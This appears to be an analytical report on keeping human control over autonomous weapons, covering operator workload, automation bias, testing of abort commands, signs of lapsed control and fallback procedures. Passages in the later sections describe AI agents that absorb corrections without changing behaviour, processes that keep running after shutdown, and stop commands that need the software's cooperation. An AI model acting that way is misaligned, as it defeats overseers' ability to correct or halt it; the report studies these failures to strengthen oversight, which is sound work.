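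Drones waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised they needed it. These unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. In the harder session, waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the software. The smallest cut was with the program that fired unless the operator vetoed the shot. Another program warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

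Only three people used each kind of software, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. The large gap between the two kinds of wait is more useful to an inspector. A test that times only how fast operators answer alerts would miss the longest delays. Some test problems should therefore raise no alert, and timing should start when the problem begins.

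Operators also misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can operate by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the error grew with the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability. If the surveillance drone can work alone for four minutes, an operator who checks it every two wastes attention that another drone may need, while one who leaves it for six lets it work badly for two.

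A force can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich describe a method in which testers give an operator more robots than anyone could use, count at intervals how many are working acceptably, and take the average. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then put the measured value into the equation to calculate interaction effort, which is hard to time because nobody can see when an operator starts thinking about a particular robot.

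### How busy an operator may be

Suppose a headquarters wants one operator to approve launches for several batteries like the one at the airfield. Each battery raises an alert about once a minute, and each decision takes 12 seconds. A battery runs for 48 seconds between decisions, so its fan-out is 48/12 + 1 = 5. But with five batteries, the operator would be making decisions the entire time. Three batteries need a decision every 20 seconds, which takes up 60 percent of the operator's time, and four need one every 15 seconds, which takes up 80 percent.

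According to Cummings and Mitchell, several earlier studies, including some of Cummings's own, found that performance drops significantly once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Their own experiment did not test this threshold. If the threshold applied to the batteries, one operator could supervise three but not four.

Queueing theory gives an independent reason to stop near that point. The table assumes that alerts arrive at random and every decision takes exactly 12 seconds. The operator has 55 seconds for each slow drone, so a decision comes too late if the alert has waited more than 43 seconds.

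| One alert every | Operator's busy time | Average wait before the operator starts | Decisions that come too late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 s | 60% | 9 s | 2% |
| 17 s | 70% | 14 s | 7% |
| 15 s | 80% | 24 s | 19% |

The operator works equally fast in every row, so decisions are late only because alerts bunch together by chance, and a real attacker would bunch them on purpose. The requirement therefore needs to limit both the number of simultaneous targets (four, in the earlier calculation) and the share of time the operator is busy, measured over perhaps ten minutes. Both limits depend on how long a decision takes. If an operator looks at each drone through a camera and needs 20 seconds to decide, three batteries would take up all of the operator's time, and staying under 70 percent would allow at most two.

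### What experienced operators managed

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) ran a series of studies with experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. They concluded that one operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three. Supervising meant watching the aircraft's health, while controlling included managing the mission and the cameras.

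The display made a great difference to how many drones an operator could supervise. In a study by Porat and colleagues, five operators with four to seven years of experience began by checking five drones against a paper list, one screen at a time. A full check of one drone took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine adding a sixth. The researchers then showed all the drones at once and marked each value as normal, a warning or a fault. The check took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. They did equally well when supervising ten drones. However, the new display did not help them find the source of a fault faster or notice sooner that a drone had left its route.

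The same five people took part in each condition, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The results still show why a rule such as "one operator for fifteen drones" must specify the task and the display. It may be acceptable for one operator to watch engine temperatures on fifteen drones but to choose targets for only three.

*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* describes another simulation, in which people found three drones relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six. One reason is that drones can get in each other's way, and the number of pairs that might conflict rises from three with three drones to fifteen with six. The software in this study reduced the burden by grouping drones into teams, so a person could direct a whole team at once.

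Grouping helps with routes and search areas, but it does not shorten the time a person needs to examine a target. If a team of ten drones finds ten possible targets, the operator still has ten decisions to make. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, written at Britain's defence research laboratory, Boardman and McNeish accept that the number of systems may exceed what people can supervise. Limits that people set in advance may then be the only feasible form of control. A commander in that position should state openly that the force is relying on those limits and should not count the operator as a safeguard.

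### Relying too much on the software

An operator with enough time may still accept whatever the software recommends. This automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system raised no alert.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice. After five practice rounds, respondents did the same timed task as the West Point cadets, telling their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

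Respondents with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance that they would change their answer was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The survey also did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a short course increases reliance. But it gives a force reason to test its operators after an introductory course rather than assume that a little knowledge makes them careful.

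Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with civilians from this nine-country survey. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets changed them nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, as a sensible user should, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check an aircraft against a guide, the civilians followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 percent of trials.

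Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education may explain their better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. When practising, they identified 77 percent correctly, against 52 percent for the civilians, who did little better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with better practice scores changed their answers less often. If skill at the task protects against automation bias, operators will need to practise identifying targets without help as well as learn about AI.

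Kahn and colleagues report earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen its system succeed a thousand times may therefore be poorly prepared for the system's first mistake. Instructors can build false targets, missing alerts and high-confidence misidentifications into exercises and record how many of these errors the crew catches. An operator who catches none has not met a competence requirement, even with a perfect score on a written test about the system's limits.

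### Long watches and lost skills

The 70 percent limit protects operators from overload but not boredom. An operator who makes one 12-second decision in a four-hour watch is busy for less than 0.1 percent of it. Cummings and Mitchell note that awareness can decline under low workload as well as high. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites older automation research in which people who had to take over after a long period of automatic operation responded later and made more errors.

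These findings don't establish a maximum shift length. Porat and colleagues' operators found the paper checklist exhausting within an hour, but a quiet watch over a well-designed display is a different task. A force can find its own limit by inserting test alerts throughout a watch and measuring response times. For example, if 95 percent of responses take at most 12 seconds in the first two hours and at most 19 seconds in the third, the operator should hand over after two hours, or the force should use 19 seconds to recalculate how many systems the operator may supervise.

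Automation can also erode skills over months. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study at several medical centres, where doctors who had routinely used AI for several months to find growths during colonoscopies found significantly fewer when they worked without it. This is some of the most direct evidence that people lose a skill when software does the work for them, but the study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. Margondai and colleagues, whose paper mainly proposes a theory, call the wider evidence "convergent rather than conclusive".

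People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. But as Margondai and colleagues point out, a person who must take over at once has no time to relearn. This matters for any plan to reduce a weapon's autonomy when control lapses. If the airfield crew has let software classify every drone for a year, the crew may be slow and inaccurate when it suddenly has to classify them manually. A force should count manual operation as a fallback only if the crew has recently shown that it can do the task within the decision window.

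### Requirements for operators and crews

The evidence for the resulting requirements is uneven, and most of it comes from simulators, surveys or other professions.

| Subject | A requirement that an inspector could check | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift length | Operators hand over before their response to inserted test alerts exceeds the limit | Fair that long monitoring harms performance; none for a particular number of hours |
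| Training on failures | Crews catch a set share of errors that instructors insert without warning | Fair that people follow wrong advice; indirect that this training helps |
| Manual practice | Crews regularly do the task without software, at the required speed and accuracy | Fair, from medicine and automation research; not from weapon crews |
| Authority to refuse | An operator may stop an attack without a superior's consent, and refusals don't count against the operator | Mostly argument and testimony |
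| Second reviewer | Someone who has not seen the first answer checks the target separately | Mixed |

Training has more official support than the other items. Kahn and colleagues point out that the 2023 Political Declaration calls on states to train people who use military AI, so that they understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Boardman and McNeish extend this to everyone who helps deploy or use a system. That should include the commander, who may otherwise demand more approvals than a careful operator can give. Organisational habits also matter. Horowitz and Kahn list an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings as one of the contributors to the Patriot accidents of 2003.

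Authority to refuse has the weakest experimental support, but without it the other measures may achieve little. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has no real power over the outcome. An inspector can look for signs of this by checking records of what happened to operators after they refused and whether anyone overturned their decisions. Boardman and McNeish also want organisations to have ways to report mistakes and losses of human control, but operators will use them only if reporting does not harm their careers.

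A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 40 percent of the software's errors and they work independently, both will miss 16 percent. If both look at the same faulty phone record, as reviewers of Lavender's suggestions might have, they will tend to miss the same errors. The second person should consult another source, such as live video. In research cited by Kahn and colleagues, independent checking was among the most effective remedies for automation bias, while some explanations of the software's reasoning made misplaced trust more likely.

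Extra people also have to coordinate. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one operator controlling the same number of systems, but the single operator had an advantage when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped. At the airfield, two consecutive 12-second reviews would reduce the number of drones the crew can handle from four to two. Two reviewers working at the same time could still handle four, but the force would need twice as many operators.

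### When people overrule correct software

More supervision can also make decisions worse, because a person who can correct the software can overrule it when it is right, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Kahn and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, can be as harmful as its opposite, automation bias.

When software is accurate, even a fairly good supervisor can increase the number of errors. If a program classifies 95 of 100 objects correctly, it makes five errors. An operator who corrects three of them but wrongly overrules four of the 95 correct answers leaves six errors, one more than the program would have made alone.

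Whether supervision is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, as well as on the number of errors. If the objects are parked lorries that the force could attack tomorrow, the four wrong refusals cause a delay, while the three catches may save the people in three civilian vehicles. If they are missiles approaching a ship, each wrong refusal may kill sailors. The case for live supervision is therefore stronger in planned strikes than in close defence against missiles, where strict limits on targets and area may protect people better.

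The cadet experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people who adjust their trust to how well an adviser has been tested should overrule good software less often. Before setting its requirement, a force can run the same cases with the software alone, operators alone and both together. The testers should record how often operators accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. If adding operators makes the results worse, the force can try a better display or more practice before deciding to remove them.

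A force could let any single operator overrule the software to stop an attack but require a second person to agree before anyone fires at an object that the software has identified as civilian. This would address the error aboard the *Vincennes* without making it harder to hold fire. The second person would need time to look, so crews facing fast threats would have to practise the procedure and show that they can complete it in the time they have to decide.

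## Testing the override and detecting a loss of control

Even a trained operator with enough time depends on the weapon responding to commands. A stop command can arrive late, go to the wrong munition, or change a display without changing what the weapon does. A force therefore has to test whether each override has the intended physical effect. It also has to keep checking during operations, because an earlier test cannot show that the radio still works.

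### Six kinds of override

The table lists overrides roughly in order of reach, from a single proposal to the whole system.

| Override | Last moment at which it works | What can defeat it in ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject a proposal | Before the approval takes effect, or before a timer approves by default | A display that hides the doubtful detail; a rule that treats silence as consent |
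| Hold fire | Just before the next launch | A noisy voice circuit; doubt about who may give the order |
| Change the mission | Before the weapon commits to a target under its old orders | Old orders that stay in its memory; a change it carries out only in part |
| Recall | While it has the fuel and a safe route to return | Jamming; a munition that cannot land |
| Abort a munition in flight | While it can still turn away or destroy itself harmlessly | Link delay; an operator who selects the wrong munition |
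| Shut down | Before the last harmful action becomes irreversible | Backup units that keep running; munitions already in the air |

A console may still accept an abort command when it is too late to stop the attack. Suppose a loitering munition is diving towards a lorry at 60 metres per second when a bus pulls up beside the lorry. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice the bus and press abort, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition needs 3 seconds to turn away. The munition travels 600 metres in those 10 seconds, so the abort works only if the munition is at least that far from the lorry when the bus appears. If it is only 400 metres away, the console will still accept the command, but the munition will hit the lorry.

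Unclear authority can delay a stop order longer than a radio link does. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The ship's captain, not autonomous software, decided to fire, but an autonomous weapon would depend on the same kind of stop order. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship launched its two missiles within about a minute. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation found that for almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. To protect the second crew, an order had to take effect within about a minute.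 An override test should therefore begin with whoever might notice the mistake, who may be in another aircraft, rather than with an operator who is ready to press the button.

The second missile's failure to hit the jet is not evidence that an in-flight abort worked. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile deactivated before impact, but the other two accounts say its motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, and neither mentions a command to stop it.

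A missile-defence test in June 2017 is better evidence that such aborts are possible. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* reports that a sailor mistakenly marked the incoming target as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself. The abort function worked as designed, but in a real attack the mistake would have let a ballistic missile through. Testers should therefore also count how often crews trigger an override by accident, and designers may want to require a second key press for commands that would leave people undefended.

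### Testing from command to physical effect

An "abort accepted" message on the console shows only that some computer received the command. Testers need an independent measurement of what the weapon did, such as a range camera that records when the gun barrel stopped moving or a radar track that shows when the munition turned. The test starts when the problem appears and ends with that physical change.

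Partial obedience is a particular risk when software plans its own actions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, describes a failure called correction absorption, in which the agent acknowledges a correction but adjusts its plan so that its behaviour hardly changes. The paper proposes measuring this by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change. If a commander tells a surveillance drone to ignore a false target and it redirects only 40 percent of the sensor time it was spending on that target, the result is 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. Those thresholds might suit a change of search pattern, but they are too low for an order to stop attacking, because a weapon that only partly complies is still attacking.

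A useful list of other faults to provoke comes from outside the military. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed how an AI developer could lose control of a coding agent that works on its own systems. They identified many ways in which a correct stop command could fail. Several have obvious counterparts in weapons:

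- The command goes to the wrong copy of the software, as when an operator aborts munition 6 instead of munition 9.
- Someone else has to relay the command, which adds delay and a chance of refusal.
- Shutdown requires the software's cooperation, so a program that has frozen cannot be shut down.
- Processes that the software started earlier keep running after it has stopped.
- The command interrupts an operation halfway and leaves the system in a worse state.

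A flying weapon can remain dangerous after it is shut down. If the shutdown cuts power to a munition in its dive, for example, the munition may still fall on the target. Designers have to define a safe state for each phase of use, and testers have to check that the weapon reaches it.

### Slow cases and rare failures

A requirement for an abort command should state what share of commands must take effect within the time limit, such as 99.9 percent within 5 seconds, and count every late success as a failure. An average can meet the limit even when some commands take effect far too late. Suppose that in 1,000 trials, the command takes 2 seconds 990 times and 30 seconds 10 times. The average is 2.3 seconds, but one command in a hundred is 25 seconds late. If delays occur independently, a crew that uses the abort 50 times has about a 40 percent chance of at least one late command. In practice,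 delays tend to cluster because a crowded radio channel or an overloaded computer slows many commands at once, and a crew is most likely to need the abort when the system is busy.

Testers need many trials to show that an override rarely fails. If it failed 1 percent of the time, the probability that 300 trials would all succeed is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1 percent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

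| Result | Failure rate it supports, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 50 trials, no failures | Below about 6% |
| 300 trials, no failures | Below 1% |
| 300 trials, one failure | Below about 1.6% |
| 470 trials, one failure | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 trials, no failures | Below 0.1% |

These figures assume that the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand and did not dismiss any failure as a fluke. They also hold only for the conditions tested. Three hundred successes in calm daytime weather, with one crew and a clear radio channel, do not provide the same assurance for a jammed channel at night. If the testers spread 300 trials evenly over six conditions, each condition has only 50, so a perfect record supports a failure rate below 6 percent in each. After a software change, testers must restart the count unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the path of the command.

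No force will abort 300 expensive missiles in flight to test the override. The interceptor that destroyed itself in 2017 was on only its fourth flight test. A force can run most trials on the ground with the real console, radio and flight computer, and use a few live flights to check that the ground results match. The claimed failure rate then depends partly on how well the ground set-up imitates flight, and testers should state this beside the rate in their report.

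### Signs that control has lapsed

An override that passed its tests helps only while the test conditions hold. The following thresholds suit a battery like the hypothetical one at the airfield, where the operator has 55 seconds to deal with a drone, a decision takes 12 seconds, and the camera takes 8 to turn and focus. They are starting points for trials and do not come from experiments.

| Sign | A possible threshold | How it can mislead |
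| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing staff | The console has no qualified operator for 10 seconds while the battery can fire | A login shows who signed in, not who is paying attention |
| Link delay | The round trip exceeds 1 second in three checks in a row | Short test messages may travel faster than video |
| Growing queue | An alert has waited 30 seconds; after 43 it is too late to decide | An empty queue may mean that the radar is missing drones |
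| Approvals faster than the evidence can be read | More than 1 approval in 20 comes within 8 seconds of the alert | The operator may have been watching the drone already, and a slow approval may follow no examination at all |
| Almost no refusals | Operators refuse fewer than half as many proposals as sample checks predict | The software may have had an easy week, or operators may refuse at random to look careful |
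| Use outside tested conditions | Any listed value, such as drone speed, radar range or software version, leaves its tested range | Each value may be within range while the combination is new |

A lack of refusals is a meaningful warning sign only over a large sample of proposals. If the software is wrong in 10 percent of its proposals, 50 proposals without a refusal should worry a commander. If it is wrong in 1 percent, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37 percent chance of finding nothing to refuse in 100 proposals. At that rate, it takes about 300 proposals without a refusal to justify suspicion, by the same calculation as for the override trials. Commanders can therefore use this sign in a weekly review, but it tells them very little during a single raid.

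Missing staff, link delay and the queue are better suited to live monitoring, although a crew can have evidence of a fault and not act on it, as happened on the *Gettysburg*. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, as had the ship's system for telling friend from foe. According to The Washington Times, the watch changed while the fighters were returning, and the new operators did not know about the identification fault. Every seat was filled, so a check for missing staff would have found nothing wrong. A staffing requirement should include a handover in which the incoming operator confirms the state of each system the override depends on.

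According to the times reported by Marine Corps Times, Link 16 also went down for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the ship fired. A monitor that checked only whether the link was up would have raised an alarm and then cleared it, even though the identification fault remained and the crew still believed that both systems worked. Monitoring should therefore cover the quality of the picture, such as the age of each identification, as well as the connection.

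Slow deterioration is harder to see. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) draw on older safety engineering work to explain that controls often weaken while nothing goes wrong, because people take the absence of accidents as proof of safety. They recommend regular audits and formal control of changes to catch the weakening before an accident. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff at an AI company could weaken controls by deleting monitoring rules that have never caught anything, granting more exceptions and leaving review capacity unchanged while the work grows. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they loosen control. A unit under pressure for faster approvals could do the same by raising its queue limit and shortening its handovers in the same month. The thresholds therefore need their own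 audit against the values used in the original tests.

### False alarms, confirmation and resuming

A monitor that checks one of these signs every minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If 1 percent of the checks wrongly report a lapse, the crew gets about 14 false alarms a day, and operators will be slow to answer later alarms. Carlucci and colleagues include this among their loss scenarios, explaining that an unnecessary intervention reduces trust, so people become less likely to issue or obey a necessary one.

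A monitor can wait for a second bad reading in a row before it declares a lapse. This reduces false alarms to about one a week if the errors are independent, but it adds a minute of delay, during which the airfield battery could fire several times. Checking more often shortens the delay. If the monitor checks every 5 seconds and requires three bad readings in a row, it confirms a clear fault within 15 seconds and raises a false alarm about once every two months.

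Errors are rarely independent, however. Heavy rain may disturb a sensor for an hour, in which case three bad readings are hardly more informative than one. Requiring confirmation can also hide real lapses. If each check detects a real fault 90 percent of the time, the chance that three successive checks all detect it is only 73 percent. The designer has to measure both false alarms and missed faults on recordings from actual use, including some of known faults.

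The confirmation period must also fit the harm that the weapon could do while the crew waits. If a drone is in transit with its weapon disarmed, the crew can wait a minute. If a gun can hit a friendly helicopter in four seconds, the crew should treat a single failure to acknowledge a stop command as a lapse. Between these cases, the system can withhold new launches after the first bad reading and declare a lapse only after the third. This reduces the danger of waiting, but a false alarm still interrupts a defence.

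A system with a single threshold can switch modes repeatedly when a reading hovers around it. Suppose a battery leaves automatic mode whenever link delay exceeds 1 second and returns as soon as the delay drops below that. On a bad radio channel it may switch back and forth several times a minute, and the operator will lose track of which mode it is in. Engineers prevent this by setting separate thresholds for leaving and resuming. The battery might leave automatic mode at 1 second and become eligible to resume only after the delay has stayed below 0.6 seconds for ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds should exceed the normal variation of the reading. Sahoo's table of response levels has a single boundary, at a score of 0.6, between close monitoring and a mode in which agents may take only reversible actions, so a wavering score could switch the agents repeatedly.

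Sahoo also proposes that the system issue small, harmless corrections that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary commands, and measure whether the agent obeys. For example, a drone might receive an order to shift its patrol by 200 metres. Such probes can reveal a dead link or an unresponsive agent before anyone needs to stop an attack. They cannot replace the full override trials, because a drone that shifts its patrol may still fail to abort a dive if the two commands run through different software.

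### When the system acts faster than people can intervene

Carlucci and colleagues turn the comparison between human and machine speed into a set of constraints. They use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the dangerous states a system could enter, then reverse each into a condition that must hold, and add what must happen if it does not. One of the eight dangerous states is that the system operates faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. It leads to three constraints:

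1. For any action relevant to safety, detection and intervention must take less time than the system takes to act.
2. If they take longer, the system must detect the gap and slow itself down, or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.
3. If losses have already occurred because of the gap, the system must halt the AI. People must audit what it did, repair the harm and change the design to prevent future gaps before the AI resumes.

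According to the analysis, an AI used outside tested conditions must stop its task or continue in a degraded mode under closer oversight. It must also be possible to shut the AI down safely at any point during operation. If that becomes impossible, the AI may take no further safety-relevant actions until safe shutdown is possible again.

In a weapon, the first constraint means that the stop command must work before the next irreversible action, in slow cases as well as on average. Suppose the airfield battery can classify a drone and launch within 15 seconds, but its operator has a backlog and now needs 25 seconds to notice and stop a wrong launch. Under the second constraint, the battery would have to delay each launch by more than 10 seconds, or hold launches until the operator catches up. The battery has time to wait when it faces a single slow drone, but it would be hit if it held its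 launch against a missile that arrives in 20 seconds.

The analogy with a coding agent is weakest here, because a company can nearly always let code wait for review, but delaying a defensive weapon may cause harm. The rule therefore suits planned strikes, search missions and decision support better than close defence. For fast systems, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a controller who cannot react to feedback in time may need to act on predictions instead. For a commander, that means relying on limits set before the weapon starts, but predictions about a complex, fast AI system may be poor.

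Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, gave no numerical thresholds, and did not test whether slowing an AI system restores control in practice. Their paper shares an author and a method with Barrett and colleagues' study, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The constraints from Carlucci and colleagues are still more useful to an inspector than what Annett and Giordano (2025) demand in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, which is that the ability to intervene remain "functionally immediate". But Annett and Giordano also ask for warning signals early enough for a person to respond before the consequences occur, and a tester can time those signals.

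### Scoring control with a single number

Several researchers have tried to combine signs like these into one score. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) rate each cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions of meaningful human control, then add the weighted ratings.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 0.25 | The state has analysed the weapon's behaviour across all its intended uses |
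| Prediction | 0.25 | It can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible |
| Audit | 0.10 | Someone outside the unit can review a log of every action |

The scoring guide for the override is useful on its own because it requires reviewers to check the communications link as well as the abort control. A weapon with no means of aborting scores 0, and one whose abort needs a channel that may be unavailable scores 0.5.

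The pass mark depends on how likely the most civilian-looking target is to be civilian. The mark is 0.875 when that probability is 0.85, and 0.98 when the targets are wholly civilian. The calculation also sets the minimum ratio of military advantage to harm at 15, a figure that Nayak and colleagues acknowledge no court has adopted.

They also acknowledge that they found no published study that asked experts, in a structured way, for relative weights for these five dimensions. They describe how a panel of 8 to 15 experts could supply the weights but did not convene one. The override's weight of 0.30 is a design choice, which they defend by citing the importance that the EU's AI Act and ICRC guidance give to stopping a system. That importance supports a high weight, but not 0.30 specifically.

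The weighted sum causes a worse problem than the choice of weights, because a good score on one dimension can hide a failure on another. In an example from Nayak and colleagues, a weapon with perfect scores on everything except an override score of 0.60 reaches a total of 0.88 and passes the 0.875 mark, although their standard requires 0.93 for the override. More troublingly, the same arithmetic passes a weapon whose actions become irreversible at the moment anyone can see them. It gets 0 for time but 0.90 overall if it has full marks elsewhere, even though its operator never has a chance to use the working abort command. To prevent such results, Nayak and colleagues also require a check of each dimension against its own minimum.

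The study's failing results are more robust than its one pass. All eleven real cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66 and would fail under any choice of weights. Only a hypothetical defensive system passed, with 0.91. Three copies of a language model, scoring the same cases independently, agreed closely with one another but gave the hypothetical system 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark. Copies of one model are likely to share their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scoring guide works. The gap between their scores and the human ones shows how easily a narrow pass can become a failure.

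Sahoo uses the lowest of six measures as the score, so a fresh link cannot hide a drone's failure to follow corrections. But one of the six measures is the remaining share of an "irreversibility budget", a limit that the commander sets on actions that are hard to undo. Once the drone has used more than 40 percent of that budget, the score drops below 0.6, and the published rules freeze the rest. A commander who grants a budget of 5 can therefore use only about 2, even if control is otherwise perfect. The framework has been illustrated only with an invented surveillance mission, in which such problems did not arise.

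*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for AI agents that act in the physical world, has a composite score with 22 adjustable parameters. The paper reports that nobody has calibrated them against evidence. It recommends publishing the score for each dimension beside the total, recalculating rankings under at least three sets of weights, and reporting any reversals. A force could use the total score to compare two designs or to notice a trend over several months. It should use the individual requirements to decide whether control has lapsed, because an excellent audit log does not make up for an operator's inability to stop the weapon in time.

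## Choosing between reduced autonomy and suspension

Once a crew has detected a lapse of control, someone has to decide whether the system should keep operating with less autonomy or stop. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Article 57 provides a test for this choice, so the procedure below is a proposal based on the purpose of control requirements and does not bind any force.

### Six questions in order

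1. Which requirement failed, and what did it guarantee?
2. Can people restore it before the system next does something irreversible?
3. Is there a tested mode with less autonomy in which the remaining control is enough?
4. Can the operator carry the extra work in that mode?
5. What harm would stopping cause?
6. Is the stopped state itself safe?

If the crew cannot restore the requirement in time, the answers to the third and fourth questions determine whether reduced autonomy is available. If either answer is no, the default is suspension, and the last two questions cover its drawbacks and how to carry it out. A commander who starts with the fifth question will nearly always find a reason to continue, because stopping a defence always has some drawback.

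The response to a failed requirement depends on what that requirement guaranteed. If the airfield battery's log stops recording, the operator can still prevent a launch, so the crew can keep written notes and repair the log after the raid. If the stop command fails, nobody can prevent a wrong launch in automatic mode. A single fault can also break several requirements at once. If the whole console crashes, the crew loses the air picture, the approval button and the stop command, so it cannot fall back on approving each launch individually.

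The time available for a repair depends on what is approaching. Suppose the console needs 90 seconds to restart. If the radar screen is empty, the crew can lock the launchers and restart the console. But a drone flying at 50 metres per second takes only 70 seconds to travel from the edge of radar range to the last point where the battery can engage it. If the drone appears just as the restart begins, the console will come back at least 20 seconds too late. The crew should set a deadline before starting a repair, because the technician may underestimate how long it will take.

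A mode with less autonomy is an acceptable alternative to suspension only if testers have measured how well it works, the crew has practised it recently, and it does not depend on the part that failed. If the stop command fails, the crew can still use individual approval, because the battery doesn't launch without an explicit order. But individual approval is not an adequate fallback for a failed identification system if the operator relies on the same wrong data as the software.

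The harm from stopping varies more than anything else in the procedure. Suspending a planned strike on parked lorries may delay it by a day, while suspending the airfield battery may lead to deaths within a minute. The estimate of harm should account for whatever else protects people, such as shelters or a neighbouring battery. If stopping would be disastrous and no lower mode is good enough, every option breaks a requirement or leaves people exposed. A commander who then continues should record this as an exception, not as reduced autonomy.

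A crew with 55 seconds to deal with a drone cannot work through six questions. The force has to answer them beforehand for every failure it can foresee, and give the crew the results. For the airfield battery, they might look like this:

| What failed | Prepared response |
| --- | --- |
| The log | Continue, take written notes and repair the log after the raid |
| The stop command | Individual approval, with at most four slow drones at once |
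| Radar range, because of rain | Individual approval, with at most two slow drones at once |
| Supervision, because the only trained operator has left | Hold launches and call the reserve operator |
| Identification, for software and operator alike | Suspend |
| The whole console | Suspend, send people to shelter and ask the neighbouring battery for cover |

The list also needs a default response to failures that nobody foresaw. For a weapon that searches for targets, the default can be to stop attacking. For close defence, the force has to decide beforehand whether to accept the danger of firing wrongly or the danger of not firing.

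### Giving more work to an overloaded operator

If control lapsed because people already had too many decisions to make, returning more of them makes the lapse worse.

Suppose a contact reaches the battery every 10 seconds during a long raid. The software handles two out of every three and passes the doubtful one to the operator, who needs 12 seconds for each and is therefore busy 40 percent of the time. Then the software starts to mislabel drones, and the crew returns every decision to the operator, who now receives 12 seconds of work every 10 seconds. Even though the operator works without pause, each contact waits two seconds longer than the one before it. By the 23rd contact, less than four minutes later, the wait exceeds the 43 seconds that the operator can spare. If the raid continues at that pace, every later decision is also late.

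The operator can catch up only by skipping contacts or by approving them without looking. Either way, control is weaker than before the change, when a person at least examined the doubtful third. But the log now shows a human approval for every launch, so an investigator who reads only the log could conclude that the crew had restored control.

The force therefore has to reduce the amount of work along with the autonomy. To keep the operator below the 70 percent workload limit, contacts may arrive no more often than about every 17 seconds. In this raid, the battery would have to shed at least 42 percent of them. It could do so in three ways:

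- A smaller area: a neighbouring battery takes over half of the sky.
- Fewer targets: the battery engages only drones that are heading for the barracks or the fuel store.
- A slower tempo: the force sends out fewer systems at a time, or makes each one wait longer before it acts.

The last of these suits a force searching for targets, but a defender can hardly use it because the attacker decides how fast the drones arrive. A defender who handles fewer contacts has to hand the rest to someone else or leave them unengaged, and leaving them unengaged is a partial suspension.

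An order to reduce autonomy should specify both the new control mode and the reduced workload, for example "individual approval, northern sector only, no more than three contacts a minute". The crew can check those limits against the radar screen. An order to "return to manual control" doesn't specify how much work the operator will receive or what happens to the rest of it.

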